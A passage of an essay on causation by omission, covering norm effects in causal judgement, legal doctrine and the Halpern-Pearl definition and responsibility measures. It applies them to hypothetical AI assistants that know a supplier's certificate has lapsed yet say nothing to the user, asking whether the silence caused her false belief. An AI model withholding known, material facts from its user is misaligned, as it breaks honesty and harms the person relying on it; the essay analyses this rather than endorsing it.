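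The remaining reason applies to anything with a design, and Hitchcock and Knobe illustrate it with an omission. Lauren is supposed to oil the machines in a factory and Jane is not. Neither of them oils the machines, and one breaks down. Having Jane oil it would have prevented the breakdown, but the production line relies on her being elsewhere, so something else might have gone wrong. In an earlier experiment by Knobe, participants rated the claim that Lauren caused the breakdown at 3.34 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the same claim about Jane at 0.37.

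This argument shows that the judgements are useful, but not that they are true, since a bias can also be useful. Alicke himself suggests that naming the most blameworthy person as the cause may warn others not to act as that person did. To show that people are not just looking for someone to blame, Hitchcock and Knobe need cases in which a norm is broken and nobody is to blame for the result.

They tested two such cases in a survey of 3,422 people. In one, a machine short-circuits because a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time, though only the black wire is supposed to touch it. Participants rated the red wire's contact 4.9 as a cause on a scale from 1 to 7, and the black wire's 2.7. In the other, a hospital forbids doctors to use a certain drug for kidney problems because of its side effects. A doctor approves it anyway, a pharmacist confirms that it is in stock,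 and the patient recovers. Participants rated the doctor's decision 3.9 as a cause of the recovery, and the pharmacist's confirmation 2.5.

The wires are better evidence against the bias view than the doctor is, because nobody praises or blames a wire. People can't blame the doctor for a recovery, but they may want to give him credit for taking a risk that paid off, and even his score was just below the middle of the scale. Someone determined to defend the bias view could still say that participants were thinking of whoever put the wire there.

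### The broken lever

Phillips and Kominsky designed a story that leaves less room for this reply. A vending machine in a university department has levers that dispense pencils and erasers. Professor Smith pulls the red lever and an administrative assistant pulls the black one, and later a student who needs a pencil for a test can't get one. In one version professors are not allowed to take pencils, and Smith knows it. In another he wants only an eraser, but the red lever is faulty and also gives him a broken pencil. He is new and doesn't know about the fault.

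Of the 403 participants, 258 answered the comprehension questions correctly. When Smith broke the rule, these participants tended to single him out as the cause, but not the lever he had pulled. When the lever was faulty, they tended to single out the lever instead. Their answers to other questions confirmed that they did not find the fault surprising or think it wrong of Smith to pull the lever, so neither rarity nor morality explains why they chose the lever.

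The accountability view has no obvious explanation for this result. Its defenders could point out that people say a faulty brake was "responsible" for a crash. But "responsible" there seems to mean only "the cause", so this usage can't explain why people call the brake the cause.

The story also helps the competence view in the case of the chemicals in Tom's garden. A norm about which fertiliser to use applies to gardeners, not to fertilisers. If people respond to Benni's disobedience by imagining that he had obeyed, they imagine him acting differently but leave the way the chemical works unchanged.

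### Agents who did not know

Ignorance is harder for the competence view to explain. Benni uses the wrong fertiliser whether or not anyone has told him the rule, so one might expect his action to be equally abnormal either way. But there is strong evidence that ignorance matters. Kirfel and Phillips (2022), in *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance*, repeated twelve published studies in which breaking a norm affected some judgement that isn't obviously about norms, such as whether an agent caused an outcome or acted freely. They added versions in which the agent did not know they were violating the norm, and found that the effect depended largely on whether the agent knew.

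They also found that people are less likely to think about what an ignorant agent might have done instead, which is how the sampling explanation would account for the result. Kominsky and Phillips had already reported something similar for causal judgements in *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools*. But a defender of the responsibility view can say that people don't consider alternatives for Benni because they have already decided that he isn't responsible. A further experiment by Phillips and Kominsky partly answers this. They used a version of the vending-machine story in which nobody breaks a rule and both levers that are pulled work properly, and asked some participants to think of other ways things could have gone. This changed their causal judgements in the same way a broken norm does.

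Hitchcock and Knobe's argument suggests another explanation. If Tom forgot to tell Benni about the rule, Tom's forgetting is the thing most worth changing, and if Alex lied, the lie is. The experiment asked participants only about Alex and Benni, so they could not say that Tom's silence was the cause.

Evidence from children doesn't settle whether the effect of norms shows competence or bias. *The role of prescriptive norms and knowledge* (2016) compared adults with five-year-olds. Both groups tended to choose the person who broke the norm as the cause, but only the adults made an exception for someone who didn't know about the norm. The effect of norms might come first and allowances for ignorance later, or young children might simply blame people who couldn't have known better.

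### The green cap

The newest evidence for bias concerns rules unrelated to the harm. In Güver and Kneer's story, Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the stage effects, launches coloured powder over the crowd. Neither knows that the powder can burn. Mark's cigarette sets it alight, and several people are injured.

One group of participants read that the festival had banned smoking. Another read that it had banned going topless and that Mark was in his underwear. A third read that the organisers had asked everyone to wear a green cap, to break a world record, and that Mark had agreed but then didn't. Güver and Kneer compared each group with people who had read about no rule at all. They then repeated the experiment with new participants, each of whom judged a version with a rule and the version without one on the same page. The table shows how much breaking each rule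 raised agreement that Mark caused the injuries, measured in standard deviations:

| Rule Mark broke | Separate groups (195 people) | Side by side (287 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No smoking | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| No going topless | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Wear a green cap | 0.45 | −0.04 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the side-by-side figures measure differences within each person's answers. Even so, the irrelevant rules had a moderate effect in one design and almost none in the other. When people could see that the cap was the only difference, more than 80% gave Mark exactly the same causal rating with and without it.

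This is difficult for the responsibility view, because not wearing a cap does not make anyone more responsible for a fire. It is also difficult for the competence view, because the powder would still have caught fire if Mark had worn the cap. The best reply is probably that breaking any rule draws attention to Mark, and people then imagine him behaving differently in other ways, including not smoking. But then they are imagining changes to the wrong thing, which is a kind of bias even if they don't want to blame him.

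The same experiment gives less support to the idea that every effect of norms is a bias. The smoking ban still made a substantial difference when people saw both versions, and only about a third of them rated Mark the same in each. Güver and Kneer argue that this effect is also a bias, because beliefs about what Mark knew or wanted did not explain it. In later experiments, neither did beliefs about whether the harm was foreseeable. That is a problem for the responsibility view, which requires that something relevant to responsibility connect the rule with the judgement. The competence view requires only that smoking was against the rules and that the injuries depended on the smoking.

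### The predictions compared

| Case | Bias | Accountability | Responsibility | Competence | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty object, nobody to blame | No effect | No effect | No effect | Effect | Name the object |
| An agent who did not know the norm | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Effect, unless ignorance changes what people imagine | Mostly excuse the agent |
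| A norm broken with a good result | Little effect | Possible effect | Possible effect | Effect | Name the norm-breaker, but less readily |
| An event that is only unusual | Needs another explanation | Needs another explanation | Needs another explanation | Effect | Results differ |
| An irrelevant norm | Effect | Possible effect | No effect | No effect | Name the norm-breaker until they compare the cases |

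For good results, the table relies partly on studies cited by Kirfel and Phillips, which found that breaking a norm influences causal judgements less when the outcome is good. *The good, the bad, and the timely* points out that the professor's taking a pen was wrong in two ways, because it broke a rule and had a bad effect. If only the broken rule mattered, good and bad results should produce the same judgements. The weaker effect for good results suggests that blame influences the judgements, and the doctor's higher score suggests that other things do too.

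Unusual events don't clearly favour either side. Nobody blames a coin for landing heads, yet whether people named the coin as the cause of a win depended on how unlikely the dice roll was. Samland and Waldmann accept that what is usual affects ordinary causal reasoning, and use accountability only to explain the effect of rules. Their view is consistent but needs two explanations for very similar patterns. The competence view explains both patterns at once but has trouble with the pen-takers' habits. It also has to explain Kirfel and David Lagnado's finding that an agent's unusual action seems more of a cause only if the agent knows what it will lead to.

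Defenders of the bias view also have to explain why, in Icard and colleagues' experiment, breaking a rule lowered the causal ratings when either person's action would have been enough to produce the outcome.

### What a formal theory should reproduce

If the effect of norms is a bias, a theory of causation should not reproduce it, just as a theory of probability should not reproduce the gambler's belief that a number is due to win because it has been losing. Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ordering would then be part of psychology, and the theory of causation would consist of their equations and the Halpern-Pearl definition. The accountability view leads to the same conclusion without implying that people are mistaken, since a theory of causation doesn't need to determine who is accountable. In both cases the problem of profligate causes returns, because without the ordering the definition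 counts Carlos's omission as a cause of the plant's death.

If people are using the concept of causation competently when norms affect their judgments, a theory of causation should include norms and explain what normality is. Bebb (2021), in *A New Normal for Accounts of Causation*, takes the competence view and criticises most theories that rely on normality for never analysing it.

A theorist can accept some effects of norms and reject others. Halpern and Hitchcock's ordering of worlds by normality already leaves out the clearest case of bias. If a world differs from the actual one only in that Mark doesn't smoke, and so nobody is hurt, a rule about caps doesn't make it more normal, because he isn't wearing a cap in either world. A smoking ban does make it more normal. So the ordering, applied variable by variable, reproduces the effect that persisted in the side-by-side comparison and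 not the ones that disappeared.

It is less clear whether the effect of norms on judgements about omissions would persist under the same comparison. In Henne's experiment with the loose wire, the effect disappeared once participants saw all the machine's possible states, but nobody in that story had promised anything. A closer test would show the same people two dead plants and two neighbours who stayed at home, only one of whom had promised to water. It would then ask whether each neighbour's omission caused a plant's death.

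## Abnormality and voluntary acts in legal theories of causation

Judges have to decide which omissions are causes, even if psychologists disagree about how norms affect causal judgements. According to Stark's *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation* (2025), English courts seem to have held people liable for causing death by omission since at least the sixteenth century. The best-known account of how judges choose is *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They argue that lawyers mostly select causes as ordinary speakers do, and that this selection follows principles, although Mill had called it capricious.

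### Abnormal conditions and free acts

Hart and Honoré pick out two kinds of condition as causes:

- An abnormal condition is one that departs from the usual or expected course of things.
- A voluntary act is a free and deliberate act by someone who knows what they are doing.

When a train derails at a bent rail, its speed and weight are as necessary to the accident as the bend. But trains have the same speed and weight on journeys that end safely, so people call the bent rail the cause.

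A later voluntary act usually ends an earlier agent's causal responsibility. Suppose a man drops a lit cigarette in some bracken and starts a small fire. If an ordinary breeze spreads it and the forest burns down, he caused the forest fire. If the flames are dying when someone else deliberately pours petrol on them, that person caused the forest fire and he did not, even though the forest would not have burned without his cigarette.

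An omission can be the abnormal condition when a practice or duty leads people to expect the missing act. In Hart and Honoré's example, "lack of water" won't satisfy us as an explanation of why the flowers died if we know that a gardener had agreed to look after them. The 1902 case *Pittwood* has the same form. A railway employed Pittwood to keep the gate at a crossing shut when trains were passing. He went to lunch and left it open, and a train hit a hay cart, killing a man. A farmer in the next field could perhaps have shut the gate too, but nobody expected him to.

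This is close to McGrath's view, but the rule about voluntary acts can also relieve one person of responsibility because of what another person did later. Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, uses two cases to show that how far it does so depends on the branch of law. In one, an attacker leaves his victim badly hurt in a dangerous area, and a member of a rival gang finds the victim and shoots him dead. Criminal lawyers generally accept that the attacker did not kill the victim, even if he foresaw the shooting. In the other, a decorator went out and left a customer's front door unlocked, and a thief walked in. The decorator had to pay for what the thief took.

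### Moore's objection

Moore thinks neither principle belongs in an account of causation. His argument about omissions starts from the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the person's act. When someone has failed to act, there is no act to take away, so the court asks whether the harm would have happened if he had done something. Moore regards this as a different question, about whether the person could have prevented the harm.

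Babcock, in *Cabining Criminal Omission Liability*, quotes Moore's remark that the crudest mistake here is to think a legal duty can turn a non-cause into a cause. On Moore's view, Pittwood did not cause the death, but he was liable because he had a duty to prevent it and failed to do so.

The verdict can be the same whether or not the law treats a failure to act as a cause. Stark suggests that a judge could tell the jury to convict only if they are sure that the result would not have followed had the defendant done his duty. But homicide offences formally require the defendant to have caused death. Some judges have sounded uneasy about this, and one said in 1893 that a prisoner's neglect had at least hastened a death, "if it did not actually cause it".

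Moore also rejects the rule about voluntary acts. Free choices have causes, including what other people have done, even if people may think of them as fresh starts. Simester agrees that choices have causes, but defends the rule on the ground that nobody should have the power to make someone else a criminal. In one case, an estate agent lawfully put up a For Sale board, and a competitor then put up another at the same property, where displaying two was an offence. The House of Lords quashed the first agent's conviction. Simester's argument explains why the rule is stricter in criminal law than in compensation cases, but it makes the rule a principle of fairness rather than of causation.

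### Wright's test

Richard Wright, a legal scholar, takes omissions to be causes but keeps norms out of the causal question. In work published in 1985, he separated three questions that courts often run together: whether the defendant's conduct was wrongful, whether the wrongful part of it contributed to the harm, and whether there are reasons of policy to limit liability. Only the middle question is about causation. Wright answers it with what lawyers call the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set":

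A condition was a cause of an outcome if and only if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it.

The test handles overdetermination better than the but-for test. When lightning and an arsonist's match would each have burned down the forest, the fire depends on neither. But the match, the dry trees and the oxygen are sufficient without the lightning, and they stop being sufficient if we remove the match. So the match was a cause, and by the same reasoning so was the lightning. The test also excludes acts that never took effect. In *White*, a man poisoned his mother's milk, but she died of an unrelated heart attack before the poison could work. The poison would have killed her only if she had lived until it took effect, and she didn't, so it wasn't a necessary part of any set of actual conditions sufficient for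 her death.

For Alice's plant, one sufficient set contains the heat, Barry's not watering it and Carlos's not watering it. If Carlos's omission is removed, the set no longer guarantees the death, because he might have watered the plant. His omission therefore counts as a cause under Wright's test. Wright can accept this because Carlos did nothing wrong, so no court would reach the question of what he caused. A definition of deception that borrowed Wright's test would need a similar requirement of wrongdoing. Otherwise, it would count the stranger's silence about the certificate as a cause of the user's false belief.

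### Failing to break the chain

Simester takes a position between Moore's and Wright's. His basic kind of causation, which he calls direct, is a chain of physical reactions such as a forensic scientist might trace. Omissions can't be links in such a chain, but he makes two claims about them:

- An omission can be a cause, because it can leave unbroken a chain that leads to the outcome.
- One person's omission can't relieve another person of causal responsibility, because "one cannot break causal chains by failing to break them".

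The first claim concerns how the outcome came about, not just whether it would have happened. Suppose someone whose job is to fill a traveller's water bottles leaves most of them empty. The traveller finds out far into the desert, turns back and dies of thirst two days later. With full bottles, he would have gone on and died in a sandstorm the next day. Simester counts the omission as a cause of death even though it lengthened the traveller's life, because the traveller died of thirst. But Simester denies that a father's failure to get treatment for his son's smallpox caused the son's death if the treatment would have delayed death from the disease by only one day.

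Carlos also passes the test, since he too did not interrupt the plant's drying. Simester acknowledges the general problem in a footnote, saying that only the requirement of a duty to intervene excludes such cases.

His example for the second claim is a poisoned patient whose doctor makes the right diagnosis but forgets to give the antidote. The patient died of the poison, so both the poisoner and the doctor caused the death. Simester treats the English case of *Blaue* similarly. A man stabbed a Jehovah's Witness, and she refused a blood transfusion and bled to death. Her refusal, however unreasonable, could not stop the stabbing from being a cause. Hart and Honoré, by contrast, allow that an omission can sometimes relieve the earlier agent of responsibility.

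Stark criticises both claims. Against the first, he argues that Simester hasn't shown why omissions should count as causes, since liability for them could rest on a separate ground, as Moore proposes. Ordinary language doesn't show it either, because most real cases mix acts with omissions. A mother who runs a bath, puts her baby in it and leaves the room has done several things before she fails to rescue him. Stark expects more disagreement about a father who comes home, sees his child struggling in a bath that the nanny ran, and does nothing, but he has no survey to support this. In the experiments by Henne and colleagues, most people readily called an omission a cause if the person was supposed to act, though none of the stories involved someone watching a child drown.

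Stark thinks the best argument for counting absences as causes is Schaffer's point about the bullet in the heart, because a theory that excludes every absence would exclude almost everything that matters to criminal law. But if some absences are part of the physical process, they belong inside direct causation, where Simester says omissions can't be. The argument also doesn't extend to Pittwood. It shows that some absences are causes, and Stark accepts that others may not be. The heart was already keeping the brain alive when the bullet stopped it, whereas Pittwood had not yet begun to protect anyone from that train.

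Stark answers the second claim by arguing that an omission might affect who should answer for a result even if it can't break the causal chain. German criminal lawyers ask first whether someone caused a harm and then whether it is fair to attribute the harm to that person. English judges could do the same. Suppose a doctor refuses to treat a stabbed man because the two are sworn enemies, and the man dies of an infection that antibiotics would have cured. The attacker would still be a cause of the death, but a court could consider whether the doctor's refusal relieved the attacker of responsibility for it.

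Stark expects this to change few verdicts. The later omission would have to breach a duty and be either unforeseeable or a free and informed decision. The woman in *Blaue* had no duty to accept a transfusion, and it is foreseeable that a busy doctor will forget an antidote.

### An uninsured driver

In *Hughes* (2013), the UK Supreme Court made fault part of a causal requirement. Hughes was driving safely when a car on the wrong side of the road hit his head-on, and the other driver died. Hughes had no insurance, and prosecutors charged him with causing death by driving while uninsured. This was a strict liability offence, so they did not have to prove that he was to blame for the death. The court held that he had not caused it, because causing a death by driving requires "some element of fault" in how the person controls the car, and that fault must contribute more than minimally to the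 death.

The judges presented this as common sense about causation, and it matches what most participants said about Greta, the driver with the green light. Simester objects that Hughes's driving was a cause of the death, because the movement of his car supplied much of the energy in the collision. Anyone who dislikes that result, he argues, should blame the legislators who wrote the offence. He compares Hughes with Michael Massee, an actor who fired a wrongly prepared prop gun on a film set and killed Brandon Lee. Massee was not at fault, but Simester thinks he plainly caused Lee's death.

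The decision also shows that whether an act counts as a cause can depend on which norm a court uses. Hughes broke the rule requiring insurance. By that rule, a world in which he stayed off the road is more normal, so Halpern and Hitchcock's ordering would count his driving as a cause. The judges looked only for fault in how he controlled the car. That norm seems more relevant, but the choice doesn't follow from the equations for the collision. The court also said that the meaning of causation depends heavily on context, so it is risky to apply its test to other offences, let alone to deception.

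### The Crumbley convictions

On 30 November 2021, 15-year-old Ethan Crumbley shot and killed four students at Oxford High School in Michigan. Juries later convicted his parents, James and Jennifer, of involuntary manslaughter. Babcock writes that they had failed to get him professional help, remove him from school in the hours before the shooting, or secure the handgun they had given him.

Before the trials, the parents' lawyers relied on something like Hart and Honoré's rule. They argued that a person is not guilty of manslaughter for creating a situation in which someone else kills by independent means (WKAR, 2023). The Michigan Court of Appeals let the case go ahead. It said that the murders would not have happened if the parents had not bought the gun, or if they had taken their son home (Michigan Public, 2023). It also accepted a lower court's view that his decision to shoot was foreseeable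 and so did not displace their responsibility (Court TV). At that stage, prosecutors needed to show only probable cause.

Under the stricter form of the voluntary-act rule, foreseeability would not have been enough. A defender of the rule could say that it doesn't cover a troubled 15-year-old, since English judges make exceptions for the young and for people who are not fully responsible for their actions. But the state had charged him as an adult, as the defence pointed out. When families sued over the school's role, the Court of Appeals emphasised that he had made a "definite and premeditated decision", according to Michigan Public (2024). That case was decided on the immunity of public employees, so the two rulings don't contradict each other, although his decision carried different weight in each.

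The problem of profligate causes has also come up in court. Law & Crime reported that a defence lawyer warned that parents could become liable for not opening a backpack or not giving a hug, and one judge called the concern valid.

The convictions appear to stand for now. A judge refused both parents new trials in June 2025. Jennifer Crumbley then asked the Court of Appeals to acquit her, arguing that she had no legal duty to control her son (CBS News, *Jennifer Crumbley asks appeals court to throw out her involuntary manslaughter convictions*). In July 2025 the Michigan Supreme Court refused to release her while she appeals (Michigan Public, *MI Supreme Court denies Jennifer Crumbley release request*, 2025). CBS News' *Michigan Supreme Court orders new review of Oxford High School shooter's life sentence*, from after November 2025, still described both parents as convicted and mentioned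 no ruling on their appeals.

Babcock argues that people are, and should be, liable for an omission only if something they did earlier was also a cause of the harm. Buying the gun meets this condition, and Barry's promise may meet it too. McGrath's dilemma rests on the assumption that the promise could make no difference to the plant, but if Barry had promised nothing, Alice might have asked someone else. Carlos did nothing that led her to leave the plant unattended. Babcock's condition therefore distinguishes the two men by what they did, without appealing to a norm. The distinction fails if Alice had nobody else to ask, because the promise then made no difference, yet Barry's omission still seems to be a cause.

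### Signing in ignorance

Suppose the user loses money on the contract, and the assistant's developer argues that her free decision to sign it broke the chain of causation from the assistant's silence to her loss. The leading English case on voluntary acts is *Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the man's decision to inject himself was voluntary and informed. But the judges listed exceptions to the rule, including deception and mistake.

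The user's decision was free and deliberate, but she did not know that the certificate had lapsed. If the same rule applied to her loss, her signature would not break the causal chain. The exception for mistakes is enough to reach this result without first deciding whether the assistant deceived her.

The answer might change if she had noticed that the certificate was a year old, suspected it had lapsed, and signed anyway because the price was good. She would then have known she was taking a risk, as the man with the syringe presumably did. Simester says that how free and informed a decision must be is a matter of degree, so there may be no exact point at which her suspicion relieves the assistant.

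On the question of deception, her signature also can't have broken a link between the assistant's silence and her false belief, because she already held that belief when she signed. Her ignorance doesn't distinguish the assistant from the stranger, since it keeps her decision from breaking the causal chain from either one's silence. Hart and Honoré would exclude the stranger because nobody expected him to call.

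Suppose one of the supplier's salesmen had told her the certificate was valid, and the assistant knew this was false but said nothing. On Simester's second claim, the assistant's silence can't relieve the salesman of responsibility. On Stark's proposal it could, if the assistant had a duty to speak and its silence counted as a free and informed decision. It would be strange to excuse the salesman for that reason, because his lie worked exactly as he intended.

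## When several agents each stay silent

Suppose the user has two AI assistants, one for contracts and one for travel. Both know that the supplier's certificate has lapsed, but neither tells her, and she signs. Whether either silence made a difference depends on how she would have reacted to a single warning. Let C1 be 1 if the contracts assistant corrects her, C2 be 1 if the travel assistant does, and F be 1 if her false belief remains.

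A trusting user would believe either of them:

F = (1 − C1) × (1 − C2)

Neither assistant spoke, so F = 1. Setting C1 to 1 makes F = 0 × 1 = 0, and setting C2 to 1 does the same. Her false belief therefore depends on each silence, just as the plant's death depended on Barry's omission and on Carlos's.

A cautious user would ignore a lone warning and believe only two that agreed:

F = 1 − C1 × C2

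Again F = 1, but setting C1 to 1 now gives F = 1 − 1 × 0 = 1, so she stays misinformed unless both silences change. This is overdetermination, in which two or more conditions are present and changing any one of them alone would not change the outcome.

The trusting user's mistake needed both silences, since a warning from either assistant would have ended it. The cautious user's mistake needed only one silence, so the other was superfluous, like the match in a forest that lightning had already set on fire. People easily confuse the two cases, because the fact that either assistant could have corrected the trusting user may make it sound as if one silence was enough for her mistake.

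### One cause or two halves of one

Every version of the Halpern-Pearl definition counts both silences as causes of the trusting user's mistake, because each passes the but-for test. For the cautious user, the versions differ. The original definition lets us suppose that the travel assistant had spoken. The equation then becomes F = 1 − C1, and the false belief depends on the contracts assistant's silence. The same reasoning applies with the two assistants swapped, so the original definition counts each silence as a cause.

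*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) removes this freedom by letting us hold variables fixed only at their actual values. Suzy's throw still counts as a cause of the broken bottle, because we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit it. Neither assistant's silence is a cause by itself, because the other assistant was also silent and changing one silence would leave the false belief in place. Changing both removes the belief, so the modified definition counts the pair as a single cause. Halpern calls each silence "part of a cause", and suggests that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one.

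The disagreement so far may be only about words, but it becomes more serious when one agent follows another. In their review of Halpern's *Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour imagine a leader who orders his obedient gang to join him in a murder. They all shoot at once, and any one of the shots would have killed the victim. If the leader had not fired, nobody would have, so his shot passes the but-for test. Because a cause may not contain anything superfluous, the modified definition counts the leader's shot as a cause and excludes his followers' shots, even as parts of one.

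The same thing happens if the travel assistant speaks only when the contracts assistant does, so that C2 = C1. The contracts assistant's silence is then the whole cause and the travel assistant's silence is no longer part of it, although the original definition still counts both.

Rosenberg and Glymour call the verdict on the gang morally intolerable unless some plausible general principle separates responsibility from causation, but they accept the same verdict for machines. If one stuck component makes another fail, an engineer wants to know which one to replace.

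### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how much each cause mattered. To find an agent's degree of responsibility, they take the smallest set of changes that would have reversed the outcome and in which the agent's own change was needed, then divide 1 by the number of changes in the set. In an election won 11–0, six voters would have had to switch, so each of the 11 has degree 1/6. In an election won 6–5, one switch would have been enough, so each of the six winning voters has degree 1.

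If k corrections were needed and nobody offered any, each silent agent has degree 1/k, which is 1/2 for the cautious user's assistants. If one correction would have been enough, every silent agent has degree 1, however many there were. The stranger on another continent also has degree 1, so the measure doesn't help with the problem of profligate causes.

The degrees are not shares of a fixed total, which has some merit, since a bystander's responsibility should perhaps not shrink because many other people also stood by. But the measure can miss real differences. Suppose the user would believe a warning only if her auditor and at least one of the two assistants gave it, and all three kept quiet. Each has degree 1/2, although no warning could have succeeded without the auditor. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes this objection with an example of the same form,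 and proposes a measure based on the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit among players in a game. To compute it, we list every order in which the three could speak up and count how often each one's warning is the one that convinces her. The auditor's does so in four of the six orders and each assistant's in one, so the auditor's share is 2/3 and each assistant's is 1/6.

Dividing credit this way has its own limitation. With just the two assistants, each gets 1/2 whether the user is trusting or cautious, because the total is always 1 and both assistants are in the same position. Chockler and Halpern's measure distinguishes the two cases, giving 1 in one and 1/2 in the other.

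Agents often don't know which case they are in. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given what it believed. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler 2016) repeats an example in which ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. That marksman has degree of responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. An assistant that thought the user equally likely to be trusting or cautious would likewise have degree of blame ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 3/4 for keeping quiet.

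### When only one of them should have spoken

None of these measures depends on whose job it was to speak. Suppose the contracts assistant's job was to report lapsed certificates, while the travel assistant came across the lapse by chance and was not meant to comment on contracts. Then the typical value is 1 for C1 and 0 for C2.

If we write worlds as (C1, C2, F), the actual world is (0, 0, 1). The cautious user loses her false belief only in (1, 1, 0), so this is the only possible witness for either silence. The contracts assistant behaves more typically in the witness, and the travel assistant does so in the actual world. Halpern and Hitchcock's rule for comparing worlds therefore makes the two worlds incomparable, so the witness does not count and neither silence was a cause. The contracts assistant neglected its job, but its silence doesn't count as a cause because an assistant with no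 such job also kept quiet. Adding the same normality condition to the modified definition doesn't help, because the pair of silences has the same witness.

| Who was supposed to speak | Trusting user | Cautious user |
|---|---|---|
| Both assistants | Both silences are causes | Both silences are causes, separately or as a pair |
| Only the contracts assistant | Only its silence is a cause | Neither silence is a cause |
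| Neither assistant | Neither silence is a cause | Neither silence is a cause |

A modeller could decide that neglecting a duty is more abnormal than making an unexpected remark. The witness is then more normal than the actual world, so the contracts assistant's silence is a cause. The travel assistant's silence has the same witness, so it is a cause too. No ordering can distinguish two silences that share their only witness, and grading causes by their best witnesses ranks the two equally.

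We can sometimes distinguish them by adding a variable to the model. Let T be 1 if the user insists on two sources and 0 otherwise. The contracts assistant's silence then has another witness, a world in which it speaks and she believes it without a second source. If insisting on two sources is unusual for her, this world is more normal than the actual one, and only the contracts assistant's silence is a cause. If she always insists on two sources, the new witness is also incomparable with the actual world, and we get the same awkward result as before.

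If the user is always careful, a warning from the contracts assistant would have been wasted whether or not the travel assistant was also neglecting a duty. It is hard to defend the result on that ground, because the definition counts both silences as causes when both assistants neglect a duty.

### Two buttons

Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, argues that in cases like these a person can be responsible for an outcome without causing it. A chemical has leaked into a room at a plant, and the room will explode unless two workers in separate rooms press buttons A and B at the same moment. The workers cannot contact each other. Each decides to go on reading a magazine, and the room explodes. In a second story, a machine is set to press B, but the button jams. The worker at A, who knows nothing about this, goes on reading.

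Sartorio's argument, told from the position of the worker at A, goes like this:

1. The worker is responsible for the explosion when a colleague neglected button B.
2. The worker's failure to press A did not cause the explosion when B was stuck.
3. If it did not cause the explosion when B was stuck, it did not cause it when the colleague neglected B.
4. So it did not cause the explosion when the colleague neglected B.
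5. Nothing else that the worker did or failed to do caused it either.
6. So a person can be responsible for an outcome without having caused it.

She defends the first premise by pointing out that if it were false, each worker would be excused because the other also behaved badly, even though the plant blew up because they both did.

For the second, she considers someone who refuses to rescue a drowning child, not knowing that sharks in the water would have stopped any rescue. If the refusal caused the death because a rescue would have worked without the sharks, then almost any omission could cause almost anything. Her failure to carry an umbrella in Wisconsin would have caused a plant's death in Argentina, because the plant would have lived if she had carried one and someone called Larry had been disposed to fly there and water it whenever she did. This is worse than having to count the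 Queen of England's failure to water a plant as a cause of its death, since the Queen's watering it would at least have saved it.

The third premise rests on the idea that it makes no causal difference whether a person or a machine was in the other room. If your rock and another rock hit a window at the same time, what your rock did doesn't depend on whether a person or a catapult launched the other rock.

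The second premise is the doubtful one, and the original Halpern-Pearl definition rejects it. It lets us suppose that there were no sharks, in which case the child's death depends on the refusal. Normality doesn't change this, because people are supposed to attempt rescues and most beaches have no sharks. The modified definition makes the refusal part of a cause, along with the sharks. Readers who find it obvious that the refusal did not cause the death have a reason to doubt both definitions here, or at least to doubt that every part of a cause is itself a cause in the ordinary sense.

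Sartorio instead attributes the explosion to the workers' joint failure to press both buttons, which would have occurred even if only one of them had not pressed their button. She compares it to a person's failure to clap, which needs only one hand to stay still. Halpern's joint cause, by contrast, consists of both individual failures. On Sartorio's view, a person is responsible for an outcome only by being responsible for something that caused it, and each worker is responsible for the joint failure.

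She extends this to elections. Suppose a bad candidate beats a good one by 30 votes to 20, and 50 people who preferred the good candidate stay at home. No single abstention made a difference, but the lack of 11 more votes for the good candidate did, and each abstainer may share responsibility for that. Chockler and Halpern's measure would give each abstainer a degree of responsibility of 1/6, because switching five votes to the good candidate would have produced a tie, which one abstainer could then have broken. If the abstainers were the only people who could have acted differently, the degree would be 1/11.

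Moore (2012) argues the opposite in *Four Friendly Critics*. He holds that when each of two omissions was enough to leave a harm unprevented, neither person is morally responsible for it. He does not extend this to actions, because he thinks actions can be causes and omissions cannot. On his view, two people who light separate fires can both be responsible for burning down a house, but the two workers are not responsible for the explosion, since neither could have prevented it alone. Moore describes his exchange with Sartorio as trading intuitions about related cases.

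Moore and Sartorio disagree less than they seem to, since Sartorio agrees that the worker whose colleague's button was stuck is to blame only for not trying. Moore's view has the more serious problem, because it lets two people excuse themselves by pointing to each other's neglect. But Sartorio's view has a problem too. She makes the worker's responsibility depend on whether a person or a machine failed at the other button, and she doesn't explain why a mechanical failure should excuse the worker when a human failure doesn't. She notes that the philosopher Derek Parfit seems to have thought this couldn't affect the worker's responsibility.

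### The brakes that nobody applied

Lawyers usually discuss this problem through an American case about a rented car. As they tell it, the rental company failed to repair the brakes, the driver never tried to use them, and the car hit a pedestrian. Neither repairing the brakes nor applying them would have prevented the collision on its own, so under the but-for test neither the company nor the driver caused it.

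In the actual case, *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams*, Sayre (1928) wrote for the Supreme Court of Alabama that the evidence about the brakes could not be reconciled. Some of it suggested that the driver, Bertie Green, had crossed a crowded junction at high speed without trying to brake. The court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had refused to instruct the jury on that possibility. It did not find that the brakes were defective and then excuse the company.

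In *Rethinking the Saunders braking case*, Wright (2025) admits that he and others had described the case wrongly. He slightly overcorrects by saying the court held that there was too little evidence of a defect. But he still has an answer to the version they had invented. The company's failure to repair the brakes and the driver's failure to use them both seem to pass his test for a necessary element of a sufficient set, but he thinks only the company's failure caused the injury. His reason is that the missing repair had already made braking impossible, and nobody can cause a process to fail when it has already failed.

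But the opposite story is just as plausible, because a brake defect has no effect until someone presses the pedal, and nobody did. Moore says that most legal theorists, including him, cannot make sense of the idea that one omission preempts another. The order of events seems to matter when rocks are thrown at a bottle because one of them reaches it, but neither omission reached anything.

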